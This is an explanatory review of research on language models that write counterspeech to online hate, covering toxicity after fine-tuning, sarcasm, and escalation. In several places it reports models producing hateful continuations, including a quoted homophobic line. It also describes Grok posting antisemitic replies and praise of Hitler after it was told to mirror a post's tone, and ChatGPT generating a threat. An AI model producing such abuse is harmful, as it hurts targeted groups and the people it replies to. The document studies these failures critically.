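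Developers have a reason to train on such conversations, because raters in Cima and colleagues' study found the fine-tuned models' replies less artificial than those of the base model, which relied on stock phrases. But real Reddit users were the least polite writers in Song and colleagues' comparison, so a model that learns to sound like them is likely to pick up their rudeness.

### Imitation of the post

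A model with no instructions may treat a hateful post as the start of a text and write more of the same. *Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2025) tested this by giving seven models more than 26,000 hateful sentences without instructions. Given the question of why gay people "do not try to heal", one model wrote that they found the "disease" more comfortable than heterosexuality.

About 4,400 of the sentences came from the CONAN family of datasets, and the rest from a collection with more slurs and threats. A classifier then labeled each response as hateful or not.

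| Model | Hateful responses, CONAN | Hateful responses, collection with more slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68% | 35% |
| Mistral | 59% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 34% |
| Vicuna | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 8% |
| Gemini Pro | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 3% |

These rates are probably too high for some models. Piot and Parapar chose 100 CONAN sentences that had drawn a hateful response from at least one model, but people who read GPT-3.5's responses to them found no hate. The same readers confirmed the problem for Llama 2, judging 80 of its 100 responses hateful.

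When Llama 2 was instructed to answer hate with counterspeech, the share of its responses that the classifier labeled hateful fell from 68% to 11% on the CONAN sentences and from 35% to 3% on the others. Readers who checked 100 of the new responses from each collection found no hateful ones. Mistral's rates also fell, although readers still found four hateful responses to the CONAN sentences. These results help explain why Cima and colleagues' base model, also a version of Llama 2, stayed below the toxicity threshold, since its prompt included instructions to oppose the comment and be respectful.

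The tone of a post seems to affect the response. Piot and Parapar rewrote 100 CONAN posts in polite language while keeping their hateful meaning. The share of Llama 2's responses that the classifier labeled hateful fell from 57% to 16%. Because the classifier often misses polite hate, people also read the responses to the polite posts and judged 26% of them hateful. That is still well below 57%, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because one comes from the classifier and the other from people.

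Five of the seven models responded with less hate to the collection with more slurs, the opposite of what would happen if they simply copied a post's tone. Piot and Parapar suggest that slurs made the hate so obvious that models avoided copying it, while the plainer CONAN sentences led them to go along with the conversation. If so, models are most likely to imitate a post that is hostile but contains few of the words they have learned to avoid. This remains a guess because the two collections also differ in other ways.

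Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) studied imitation over longer exchanges in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*. They took five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the argument so far and asked for the "most plausible response" by the next speaker. They scored each response for insults, swearing and similar features, with "idiot" counting for about three points.

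ChatGPT was less impolite than the real speakers overall, but its responses became ruder by about one point every 15 turns of an argument. By the end it was producing lines such as "I swear I'll key your fucking car". Tantucci told Euronews (2026) that the researchers had found AI can escalate when humans do.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to predict what an angry person would say. People in these arguments became ruder over time, so accurate predictions would also become ruder. The results suggest that a developer who asks for the most realistic reply to a hostile message risks getting an abusive one. They don't show that ChatGPT would threaten a user who insulted it, or that it would do so when asked for counterspeech.

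Cima and colleagues found a more direct sign of imitation when they compared the grammar and style of counterspeech replies with those of the 128 toxic comments. Replies from the versions trained on Reddit conversations were closer in style to the comments (average distance 25.4) than replies from the base model (29.0) or the other fine-tuned versions (28.8). The closer match after Reddit training suggests that the model had learned a general Reddit style instead of copying each comment it read.

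### Instructions to match a style

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI blamed an instruction of this kind for abusive replies by Grok, its chatbot that answers users on the social network X. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok was a general reply bot, not a counterspeech system.

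xAI investigated by changing parts of Grok's instructions and observing what happened. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". One told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The third read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

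xAI said that certain instructions had made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. It singled out the instruction to follow a post's tone. In a statement covered by Engadget, xAI also said that outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

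xAI's account is useful because the company could test its own system, but it also had an interest in finding a small cause that it could easily remove. Other causes may have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. She adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role. The instruction about tone also worked alongside another that invited offence, so the episode can't show how much harm it would have done alone.

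Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post could do more harm in a counterspeech system. Grok received posts of every kind, and reflecting the tone of a friendly question is harmless. A counterspeech bot answers only posts that a classifier has flagged as hateful, so following the instruction would mean being hostile almost every time. The bot would also be instructed to oppose the post, which might stop it from praising Hitler but wouldn't stop it from insulting the recipient.

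Milder instructions about style did little harm in Cima and colleagues' experiment. The base model's average toxicity score rose only from 0.050 to 0.063 when the prompt included the recipient's past comments and an instruction to use them "to understand the user's style and personalize your response". The average was 0.113 when the prompt instead contained a summary of the recipient's style and interests. That is still low, and it is hard to interpret because more than half of those replies broke off early.

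The prompt used by Cima and colleagues may have worked better than Grok's instructions because of its wording. It asked the model to understand a user's style, which is weaker than asking it to reflect the tone of a post, and the same sentence asked for a respectful reply. They did not test the prompt without the request for respect, so the effect of that request is unclear.

### Requests for a harsh type of reply

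Asking a model for a particular type of reply can also change how toxic the reply is. *CrowdCounter* collected 3,435 replies of six types and fine-tuned four models on them. It then compared the toxicity of each model's replies when the prompt named a type and when it didn't. The table gives the average toxicity score for each type, with the change from the prompt that named no type in brackets.

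| Type requested | DialoGPT | Flan-T5 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.23 (+77%) | 0.19 (+19%) | 0.25 (+25%) | 0.30 (+88%) |
| Humour | 0.17 (0%) | 0.18 (+13%) | 0.25 (+47%) | 0.23 (+35%) |
| Pointing out a contradiction | 0.15 (+7%) | 0.17 (+31%) | 0.21 (0%) | 0.19 (+27%) |
| Empathy | 0.17 (+13%) | 0.16 (+14%) | 0.10 (−55%) | 0.10 (−38%) |
| Shaming | 0.15 (+7%) | 0.16 (+14%) | 0.15 (−29%) | 0.15 (−17%) |
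| Warning of consequences | 0.10 (−29%) | 0.06 (−60%) | 0.11 (−45%) | 0.06 (−65%) |

Requesting a specific type of counterspeech can raise or lower toxicity depending on the type, although the paper's summary says that it increases toxicity. Asking for a warning lowered the score of every model, and asking for shaming lowered the scores of both Llama models, even though these sound like the harshest strategies. Questions, which sound mild, produced the largest increases. This may be because a question such as "Do you really think all immigrants are leeches?" repeats the insult, which can raise its toxicity score. The increases are small in absolute terms, since the highest average in the table is 0.30.

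The result for shaming is less reassuring than it looks, because the models often didn't produce shaming replies when instructed to. GPT-4, which classified the replies, detected shaming in only 27% to 43% of those meant to contain it. The people who wrote the training examples were also told not to be hostile, so the experiment tested requests for firm condemnation, not requests to humiliate or insult the author.

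The most obvious way to get an abusive reply is to ask for insults directly, and a model that follows instructions well may be more likely to comply unless its safety training prevents it. xAI's line about not being afraid to offend comes closest to such a request, but its effect can't be measured because too many other factors were involved in the Grok episode.

### Model size and age

Larger models might imitate hostility better, and Saha and colleagues found that GPT-2's replies became more toxic as the model grew. Between the smallest version they tested (117 million parameters) and the largest (762 million), toxicity rose by 25% on Reddit posts, 30% on Gab posts and 44% on posts from Fanton and colleagues' dataset, where the average score went from 0.13 to 0.19. DialoGPT's scores did not rise with size on the Reddit and Gab posts, and Flan-T5's showed no consistent trend.

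Model size alone is unlikely to be the cause. In the same study, ChatGPT was much larger than the largest GPT-2 but scored lower, at 0.15, on the posts from Fanton and colleagues' dataset. Piot and Parapar also found no clear link between size and hateful responses, and attribute the differences between models to safeguards and the choice of training data.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Cima and colleagues repeated their automatic measurements with Qwen3-8B, a newer model that follows instructions better. Its scores varied less from one version to another. On average it did better than Llama 2 on some of the seven measures and worse on others, including readability. The comparison covers only average scores, so it doesn't measure how often Qwen3-8B would write a toxic reply or leave out the moderating message.

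Fine-tuning works the same way on newer models, but its side effects may differ. A newer model may retain more of its earlier safety training, or it may pick up the tone of a hostile community faster because it learns everything faster. The rates of 13.3% and 90.6% are for Llama 2, so anyone who trains a current model on a community's conversations would need to measure that model's failures.

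## Sarcasm and humour in replies to abuse

Sarcasm can ridicule a hateful claim without rude words, but only if readers realise that the writer isn't being literal. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) defines irony as saying the opposite of what one means, and sarcasm as irony that openly criticises a person or an event. Other scholars treat the two as separate.

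Defining sarcasm as saying the opposite of what is meant is too narrow for many cases. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" as an example of sarcasm, and the question in it has no opposite. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) has a looser definition that works better. It counts a text as sarcastic if its intended meaning reverses, distorts or otherwise differs from its literal one, which covers mock praise, feigned ignorance and absurd exaggeration.

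Humour is anything that amuses. A joke can be entirely sincere, and plenty of sarcasm isn't funny.

### What the reader has to work out

Suppose somebody answers the claim that immigrants "don't pay a penny in tax" with "Sure. The tax office sees a foreign passport and waves them through." To understand this reply, a reader has to know that tax offices do no such thing. The reader also has to recognise that the writer opposes the post, which is easy with a friend and hard with an unknown account. And the reply has to be noticeably far from anything a sensible person would believe. "Sure, they all get away with it" would fail as sarcasm because people say that in earnest.

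Written comments lack the tone of voice and facial expressions that help listeners notice sarcasm. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* that this can make even well-meant comments look sarcastic or insulting.

Even trained annotators disagree about what is ironic. De Grazia and colleagues had two teams of three experienced annotators label 828 Spanish-language videos, some of them counterspeech against sexism. Agreement within the teams on whether a video was sexist ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on whether a non-sexist video was ironic was 0.28 for TikTok videos, 0.11 for BitChute videos and about zero for YouTube videos. The irony figures are unstable because the annotators found few ironic videos. Still, the annotators had sound and pictures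 to help them, which readers of a written comment don't have.

Milder sarcasm may also be harder to recognise. Gao and colleagues sorted 690 lines of dialogue into seven kinds of sarcasm or none. Human readers correctly identified 67% of the "obnoxious" lines, which are openly rude, but only 57% of the "polite" ones, such as insincere compliments. Readers sometimes mistook one kind of sarcasm for another, so the figures don't measure how often they missed the sarcasm altogether. If the pattern holds for counterspeech, a developer who softens a bot's sarcasm to avoid giving offence will make it easier to misread.

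### Four misfires

**The recipient takes the reply as agreement.** The author of the tax post might answer the line about foreign passports with "Exactly, and nobody talks about it." The sarcastic reply has now added a false detail to the original claim, and bystanders see two accounts agreeing that immigrants pay nothing. A bot that posts only once can't explain the joke afterwards, as a human writer could.

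**The recipient takes the reply as contempt.** "Thank you, Professor. Where did you study tax law?" might be meant to point out that the post gives no evidence. A recipient who never went to university could notice the sarcasm but take it as a sneer at their education rather than a criticism of the claim. The wording makes this easy, because it is about the author and doesn't address what the post said about tax. Sarcasm that exaggerates the claim itself, like the line about passports, is less likely to cause this problem but more likely to be mistaken for agreement.

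A bystander may mistake a sarcastic reply for hate. "Quite right. Deport the nurses first, they're the worst" makes sense as ridicule below the original post. In a screenshot without that post, it looks like a call to deport nurses. One video in De Grazia and colleagues' collection tells parents "Do not let your son play with dolls" because of a common belief that dolls might make him gay. The researchers classify it as non-sexist irony, but a viewer who missed the irony would hear homophobic advice.

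Bystanders also have reason to be suspicious of sarcastic replies, since people who spread hate use sarcasm too. In one entry that Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected, the writer calls Syrians "our brothers" and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach after getting tired in the war. Their annotators judged the entry hateful.

**A moderation classifier removes the reply.** Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested for this kind of error on 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site. Three annotators decided whether each entry was hateful and whether it was sarcastic. Some harmless entries closely resembled counterspeech. For example, under the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", somebody wrote that minibus and taxi drivers do.

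Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, then judged whether each entry was hateful. Of the 107 entries that were sarcastic but harmless, at least one model flagged 77 as hate, and both flagged 46. The published scores imply the following error rates:

| Model | Harmless literal entries flagged as hate | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged as hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 42% | 60% |

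The researchers chose titles likely to attract hostility, so these rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts. Many of the errors involved sarcastic political criticism rather than replies to hate, and newer models may do better. But the same model made more errors when harmless text was sarcastic, and a counterspeaker who uses sarcasm under a hateful post works in this kind of hostile setting.

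Smaller classifiers that the researchers trained on Turkish hate speech caught 66% to 82% of the literal hate but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic hate. A counterspeech bot that relied on one of them would leave most sarcastic hate unanswered, while one that relied on GPT-4.1 would often mistake a sarcastic ally for a hater.

Sarcastic replies also tend to repeat a post's language to mock it. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) cites earlier research in which classifiers mistook counterspeech for hate because it mentioned slurs. In the paper's own data from hateful Reddit communities, this seems to explain little of counterspeech's high toxicity, since removing quotations and replacing common slurs with neutral words barely changed the average score.

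### The Civilbot experiment

The most detailed test of how bystanders respond to a counterspeech bot's tone comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*. They took 27 hateful posts about gender, race, region and occupation from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 write replies to each of them using eight strategies. The strategies combined three choices:

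- a question or a statement;
- a positive or a negative tone;
- an appeal to reason, such as a fact or a contradiction, or to emotion, such as a denunciation or support for the target.

Two of the researchers checked the replies, and the model rewrote any that didn't fit the intended strategy.

Fifty-two people used a simulated version of the site. Each chose eight questions to read. Under each question they saw one to five neutral answers followed by a hateful one, then filled in a short questionnaire. A reply then appeared from "Civilbot", which was labelled as the platform's official account. Participants could like the reply or write their own comment before filling in a second questionnaire. Everyone saw each of the eight strategies once, in random order, and was interviewed at the end.

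The questionnaires measured how convincing and strong the reply's reasons were, how much participants accepted the reply, and whether it changed their confidence in answering such posts or their wish to join the discussion. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

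| Measure | Positive or negative tone | Reason or emotion | Question or statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reasons | 0.104 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Acceptance of the reply | 0.576 | below 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Change in confidence and wish to join in | 0.198 | 0.453 | 0.915 |

Tone had no significant effect of its own on any measure, so the test doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that a positive tone increased confidence and willingness to take part. The type of argument mattered much more, and participants preferred appeals to reason. They found Civilbot moderately believable (3.33 out of 5) but rated the strength of its reasons at only 2.84.

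Tone interacted with the type of argument. Participants rated appeals to reason clearly higher in quality than appeals to emotion when the tone was positive, but the difference was not significant when the tone was negative. Interviewees suggested that harsh wording makes a factual argument look like venting, so readers may not take in the facts. The evidence for the interaction is weak, because it was the only significant result among six tests of this kind (p = 0.030) and could easily be due to chance.

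The experiment may also have missed a modest effect of tone. The reported effect sizes imply that the analysis treated the 416 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person. When everyone sees every version, comparing each person's ratings across versions usually makes small differences easier to detect.

In the interviews, participants were warier of a harsh tone than their ratings suggest. Some feared that hostile replies would provoke the abuser, escalate the conflict and hurt targets who already felt vulnerable. Several objected to a machine attacking a human. Others thought a gentle reply to extreme hate looked absurd, and that sharper wording would attract more attention.

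Some participants favoured a playful kind of sarcasm that Wang and colleagues call "benign offense". One explained, "it's playful, so you can attack me back", and felt that this brought the two sides closer. But this participant was imagining how a recipient would feel. No recipient took part, and nobody argued with Civilbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether playful sarcasm calms a conversation or inflames it.

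The experiment also can't isolate the effect of sarcasm. The prompt defined a negative tone as "sarcastic, mocking, critical, emotionally intense", so the negative replies mixed gentle irony with angry denunciation. If participants liked one and disliked the other, the two reactions could have cancelled out. The researchers had also replaced the word "hostile" in an earlier prompt to avoid overly toxic replies, so the finding that tone made no significant difference doesn't extend to insults.

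The participants were volunteers aged 18 to 27, nearly all of them university students, and the researchers had selected people who were interested in sensitive issues and didn't endorse hate speech. They already agreed with Civilbot's side, so they were probably more likely than other readers to recognise its sarcasm as opposition to the post. A bystander who partly agreed with the post might react differently.

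The participants wanted the bot to be civil, although their own comments under the hateful posts tended to be negative. One said that writing something harsh was a way to vent, but that AI should play a supporting role. People who approve of sarcasm from each other may not want it from a platform's official account.

### The case for humour

Humour might help a reply in three ways. It can attract attention that a standard rebuke would not. It can show solidarity with the targets by making the attacker's claim look ridiculous instead of frightening. It can make disagreement less threatening, so people respond with less anger.

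Some indirect evidence suggests that humour reduces anger. *Humor Reduces Online Incivility* (Elsayed and Hollingshead, 2022) reports two experiments in which people responded to either a humorous or a serious article. Humour reduced incivility in both, apparently because readers liked the source more and felt less angry. In the second experiment, the effect was the same whether the previous user's comment was civil or rude. But the humour was in the article and wasn't aimed at the people responding. A sarcastic reply makes fun of something its recipient has just said, which could easily make them angrier.

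The best evidence that humorous counterspeech can build solidarity comes from *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention*, in which Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri compared several ways of reducing hostility towards Muslims in a study of 2,349 people. One effective method was a video in which young Muslims, the targets of the abuse, ridiculed Islamophobic comments that people had posted under footage of a burning Muslim preschool. Watching it improved viewers' attitudes.

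The humour may not have been the only cause, since viewers also spent time with a group of likeable young Muslims. A bot could joke about the same comments, but there would be no person behind the joke for readers to get to know, and some of Civilbot's readers found its expressions of solidarity hollow.

Lasser and colleagues studied sarcasm in real arguments, using 1.15 million German tweets from 2015 to 2018, when the arrival of large numbers of refugees was dividing Germany. Classifiers estimated how sarcastic and how hateful each tweet was. The researchers then examined what followed sarcasm in the recipient's next tweet, in the rest of the discussion, and across all discussions over the following days.

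In 3,569 discussions of at least 50 tweets, more sarcasm was reliably linked to less hate in the long run, especially when many participants resembled members of Reconquista Germanica, an organised far-right group. In some discussions, hate rose briefly first. Sarcasm was also linked on average to less hate in the recipient's next tweet and over the following days, but these links were too uncertain to rely on.

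These results give only limited support to sarcastic counterspeech. The study was observational, and it counted sarcasm, irony and cynicism from everyone, including people on the far right. The measurement may also be flawed, because the Turkish results show that trained classifiers can miss sarcastic hate. If sarcasm led others to respond sarcastically, some of the hate might have become harder for the German classifier to detect, rather than rarer.

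Simple opinions without insults did better in the same data. Even when unsupported by facts, they were reliably linked to less hate over all three spans. A bot can state an opinion without readers having to work out what it means. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025) also describes a Twitter field experiment in which only appeals to empathy consistently reduced hateful behaviour.

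### How well models write humorous replies

Early language models could barely produce humorous counterspeech on request. Saha and colleagues asked ChatGPT for particular types of reply and used a classifier to check whether it had written them. ChatGPT scored close to 0.9 out of 1 for factual replies on three of four datasets, but rarely above 0.1 for humour, even when the prompt named the type. The classifier may be partly responsible for the low humour scores, since people disagree about what counts as humour.

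In a more recent comparison, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, collected 853 offensive comments on news stories from Twitter, each with a human reply. Humour and sarcasm made up 16.8% of the strategies in the human replies and 8.6% of those used by GPT-4, which received no instruction about style. GPT-4 was also hostile less often (6.9% compared with 16.0%). A model that avoids jokes by default may still be able to write them, so Lin and colleagues also requested specific strategies, giving the models examples and the news story's headline.

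The table shows the average toxicity scores of the replies to three of these requests.

| Model | Positive tone | Humour and sarcasm | Hostile language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4 | 0.038 | 0.087 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.088 |

For two of the four models, asking for humour produced higher toxicity scores than asking for hostility. All the average scores are low, and mocking quotations may have raised some of them. The models may also have toned down their replies when asked to be hostile but not when asked to be funny, in which case a request for humour could produce some rudeness that a direct request for hostility would not.

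The three GPT models' humorous replies did have the advantage of being more varied than their replies of any other type. Their uninstructed replies kept repeating the same appeals to respect. Lin and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether the jokes were funny or whether recipients would take them well.

Wang and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5. Given eight fixed examples, a detailed prompt and repeated attempts, it wrote negative replies that two researchers accepted as fitting the instructions. "Negative" included plain criticism, so this result doesn't show how good the model's sarcasm was. An automatic system would also have to detect its own failures, without two researchers to check the tone.

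Tests of general comic writing suggest that quality is improving but depends on more than model size. *HumorRank* (2026) had nine models compete in a tournament judged by other language models. Small models with special training matched much larger ones, and the better entries made more use of incongruity, brevity, escalation and absurdity. GPT-4's counterspeech was more than twice as long as the human replies in Lin and colleagues' data, which probably didn't help its humour. However, the tournament shows only how funny the models are relative to each other, and it didn't test replies to angry strangers.

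*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found signs of a trade-off between a model's general skill at humour and its sensitivity to the social effects of jokes about identity. In *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025), an automatic scorer generally rated model-written jokes as funnier when they were more toxic, and slightly funnier when they relied on stereotypes. A developer who generated ten humorous replies and automatically published the one with the highest humour score could therefore publish one of the more abusive ones.

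## Escalation within the conversation

A reply can make an argument worse even if it contains no insults. On Reddit, a user called another person a cancer, and somebody replied, "Calling others cancer is taking it too far. Mind rule 4, please." According to *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2023), an uncivil conversation followed. But the user was abusive before anybody objected, so the conversation might have been just as uncivil without the reply.

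A reply escalates a conversation if more hostility follows in that conversation than would have followed without the reply. Researchers can observe each conversation only with the reply or without it, so they have to estimate the other outcome from comparable conversations. The most reliable way is to choose at random which posts get a reply, as experimenters on X have done.

Hateful re-entry, where the recipient returns after the reply and posts more hate, is much easier to count than escalation. But someone who posts three more insults after a reply, and would have posted them anyway, has not escalated. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who abused somebody for eating fast food while knowing it was wrong. Another user objected that scolding people wouldn't convert them to veganism. The first user came back with more abuse, adding "I don't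 have to coddle an abuser". The paper presents this as a reply that intensified the conflict, but the second comment was no more abusive than the first, so the user may have just carried on as before.

Silence is also hard to interpret. A recipient who doesn't return to the conversation may have had second thoughts, may despise the person who replied, or may have gone offline. Returning isn't always bad either, since someone who comes back to ask for a source is at least arguing civilly. A system trained to treat every return as a failure would learn to end conversations that were going well.

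### What recipients did after 5,723 replies

Song and colleagues built a dataset called ReEco to study how recipients of counterspeech react. They collected 1.4 million comments posted between 2019 and 2021 in 42 Reddit communities known for hate speech. Three classifiers had to agree before a comment counted as hateful, and three others had to agree before a reply counted as counterspeech. This left 5,723 pairs of a hateful comment and a counterspeech reply. The researchers then checked whether the hateful comment's author commented again in the discussion under the reply, and whether the classifiers flagged the new comment as hateful.

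| Type of community | Pairs | Did not return | Returned with hate | Returned without hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 1,024 | 39% | 15% | 46% |
| Identity | 2,247 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| Media-sharing | 1,417 | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| Memes | 528 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Hobbies | 507 | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| All | 5,723 | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Of the recipients who returned, 30% posted more hate. The rest posted something the classifiers didn't flag, which could be anything from an apology to a sneer.

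Song and colleagues also compared the wording of the replies. Replies that preceded a recipient's return, hateful or not, had more second-person words such as "you", more negative and fearful words, and more words expressing uncertainty. Recipients tended not to return after replies with more positive words. When they did return, their comments were more often hateful after replies with exclamations and aggressive words, and more often non-hateful after replies with words about respect or longing. Words about forgiveness showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

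So addressing the recipient as "you" was associated with a return, but it wasn't one of the differences found between hateful and non-hateful returns. The main results also give only the direction of each difference, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a change of wording might matter. The software counted words from fixed lists, a method that can count "respect" in "You deserve no respect" as a respectful word.

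The researchers then trained models to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how often a model's predictions of an outcome are right with the share of real cases it finds (1 is perfect). The best model was a version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, with extra training on tasks such as recognising personal attacks. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.31 for always guessing the most common outcome. It did best on hateful re-entry (0.84) and worst on non-hateful re-entry (0.68). Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, scored only 0.33 without fine-tuning and 0.46 with it.

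### Why the ReEco results do not prove cause

A vicious post is likely to attract an angry answer, and its author is likely to go on being vicious, so aggressive replies and hateful returns would occur together even if the replies had no effect. The prediction results fit this explanation. The best type of model scored 0.82 at predicting hateful re-entry when given only the hateful post, the same as when given only the reply, and 0.84 when given both. A model can therefore largely identify the people who will return with hate before anyone has answered them.

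ReEco also leaves out conversations that stopped at the reply. The researchers found 76,009 replies to hateful comments but kept only about 22,000 comment-reply pairs that were followed by another comment. They wanted to exclude discussions that had run out, which is reasonable for studying who drops out of a live argument, but this also removes every case in which a reply ended the argument. If counterspeech was as common among the excluded replies as among the rest, including them would cut the share of hateful re-entry from 20% to roughly 6%. This is only an illustration, but it shows why the 20% figure isn't the risk that a counterspeaker runs with each reply.

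Classifier errors could bias the figure the other way. The classifiers agreed well with people who checked 200 examples of each kind (0.76 for hate and 0.79 for counterspeech). But a comment counted as hateful only if all three classifiers labelled it that way, so they probably missed some sarcastic or thinly veiled hate. Sarcasm or irony appeared in 17% of the prediction errors the researchers examined, and rhetorical questions in 49%.

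### Measuring the whole conversation

A reply can also provoke people other than the recipient. Yu, Blanco and Hong therefore designed a score for the entire conversation after a reply r:

S(r) = 0.8 × U(r) − 0.2 × C(r)

U is the sum of the square roots of each person's number of uncivil comments, and C is the same sum for civil comments. The square root makes comments from several people count for more than the same number from one person. Five uncivil comments from five people give a U of 5, while five from one person give 2.2. The researchers chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so it takes several civil comments to offset an uncivil one.

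To check the score, two assistants judged which conversation in each pair was more uncivil. They agreed on 194 pairs. The score matched their judgment in 183 of these, and the simple percentage of uncivil comments matched it in 172.

Yu and colleagues applied the score to 34,115 replies on Reddit, whether or not these were counterspeech, and called the top quarter "high incivility". That is a low bar, since the cut-off was 0.22 and a single rude comment with nothing else after it scores 0.8. The score measures only the hostility after a reply, without comparing it to what came before or to similar posts that nobody answered. A high score therefore doesn't show that the reply escalated anything, and they make no causal claim.

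Replies that preceded high incivility contained more words expressing anger and disgust and fewer positive words. They also contained more negations, more quotations from the hateful post and more uses of "you". Negations are hard to avoid in counterspeech, since even "That's not true" contains one. The word "you" isn't hostile in itself, and Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, found that it was more common in friendly or supportive comments than in abusive ones. It may prompt an answer, and people who have just posted hate often answer uncivilly.

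The tone of a reply did not always match the incivility that followed. One user answered an insult with "I think you might be the idiot here" and a slur, and little incivility followed. Cases like this made up 18% of the errors that *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* examined in its best prediction model, and civil replies followed by high incivility made up another 16%. That model scored 0.52 at predicting high, medium or low incivility. The later study used a more elaborate measure, which also counted positive comments, and reached 0.51. GPT-4o scored 0.42.

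These scores are too low for a system to rely on when deciding whether a reply is safe to post. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) nevertheless uses predictions of incivility and re-entry to steer language models. If the predictions reflect how angry the thread already was, a model trained on them could learn to avoid certain words without calming anyone.

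### Newcomers to hate groups

*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, by Daniel Hickey and colleagues, comes closer to a causal comparison because it includes people who received no reply. The researchers studied users whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit communities contained hate speech. They sorted these newcomers into 16,513 matched groups of three, each with one person who had received counterspeech, one who had received another kind of reply and one who had received no reply. They matched people on what they had written, how busy the thread was and how active they had previously been on Reddit.

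Newcomers who received counterspeech were 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another thread of the same community. Replies containing hate speech made them 3.1 points more likely to do so, presumably because such replies often welcomed them. The effect of counterspeech is small, but it goes against the fear that opposition drives newcomers deeper into a hate group. But those who left didn't necessarily change their minds, and some may have moved to a friendlier platform.

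Human counterspeech in these communities was often hostile. Its average toxicity score was 88% higher than that of replies that were neither counterspeech nor hate. When Hickey and colleagues looked only at non-toxic counterspeech, newcomers were again 2.0 points less likely to stay. For toxic counterspeech, newcomers were an estimated 12.7 points more likely to stay, but the estimate was too uncertain (p = 0.13) to rule out no effect or even a reduction.

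The researchers measured hostility within the original thread separately. For every kind of reply to a newcomer, the more toxic the reply was, the more likely it was to receive a toxic answer. Mild counterspeech also drew toxic answers more often than equally mild hate speech or other replies did. Disagreeing with a hate group in its own forum apparently attracts some hostility even when the disagreement is polite.

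The paper concludes that toxic counterspeech increases hostility from hate users in the same discussion, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about leaving. The researchers counted toxic answers from anyone, including people who might have been attacking the newcomer's side. They also didn't use the matched groups for this analysis, so angrier threads could again explain the pattern. About a fifth of the replies that the model labeled as counterspeech were something else.

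Taken at face value, the two results mean that a reply can start a quarrel in one thread and still make the newcomer less likely to return to the community. A platform judging counterspeech would need to look at both the next few comments and who left, or it would miss either the quarrel or the benefit.

### Why a reply might provoke hostility

Psychologists use the term reactance for people's resistance when they feel their freedom is being restricted. A recipient who reads "Stop posting this" may post more to prove that they can. A correction can also threaten their status by making them look ignorant. Song and colleagues suggest reactance as one reason for hateful returns, but they didn't measure whether recipients felt pressured. Their word counts don't clearly support this explanation either, because words about power were more common in replies that preceded *non-hateful* returns, which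 is surprising if shows of authority provoke people.

An audience could make escalation worse. Someone who might back down in private may feel unable to do so in front of others, especially allies. Chung and colleagues note in their review that some successful counterspeech happened in discussions between two people, though others could often read along. Hickey and colleagues found that newcomers whose comments earned more upvotes were more likely to stay, and that this link was stronger in hate groups than elsewhere. This suggests that approval matters to newcomers, but not that public criticism enrages them. Researchers could test that by sending the same reply publicly to some people and privately to others.

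People may also copy each other's emotions. Tantucci and Culpeper, in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, describe a related social pressure to match the other person's politeness or rudeness, so that people feel obliged to answer one insult with another. This explanation has the most data behind it, since toxic replies get toxic answers and angry words precede uncivil conversations. But both patterns could also occur because the threads were already heated.

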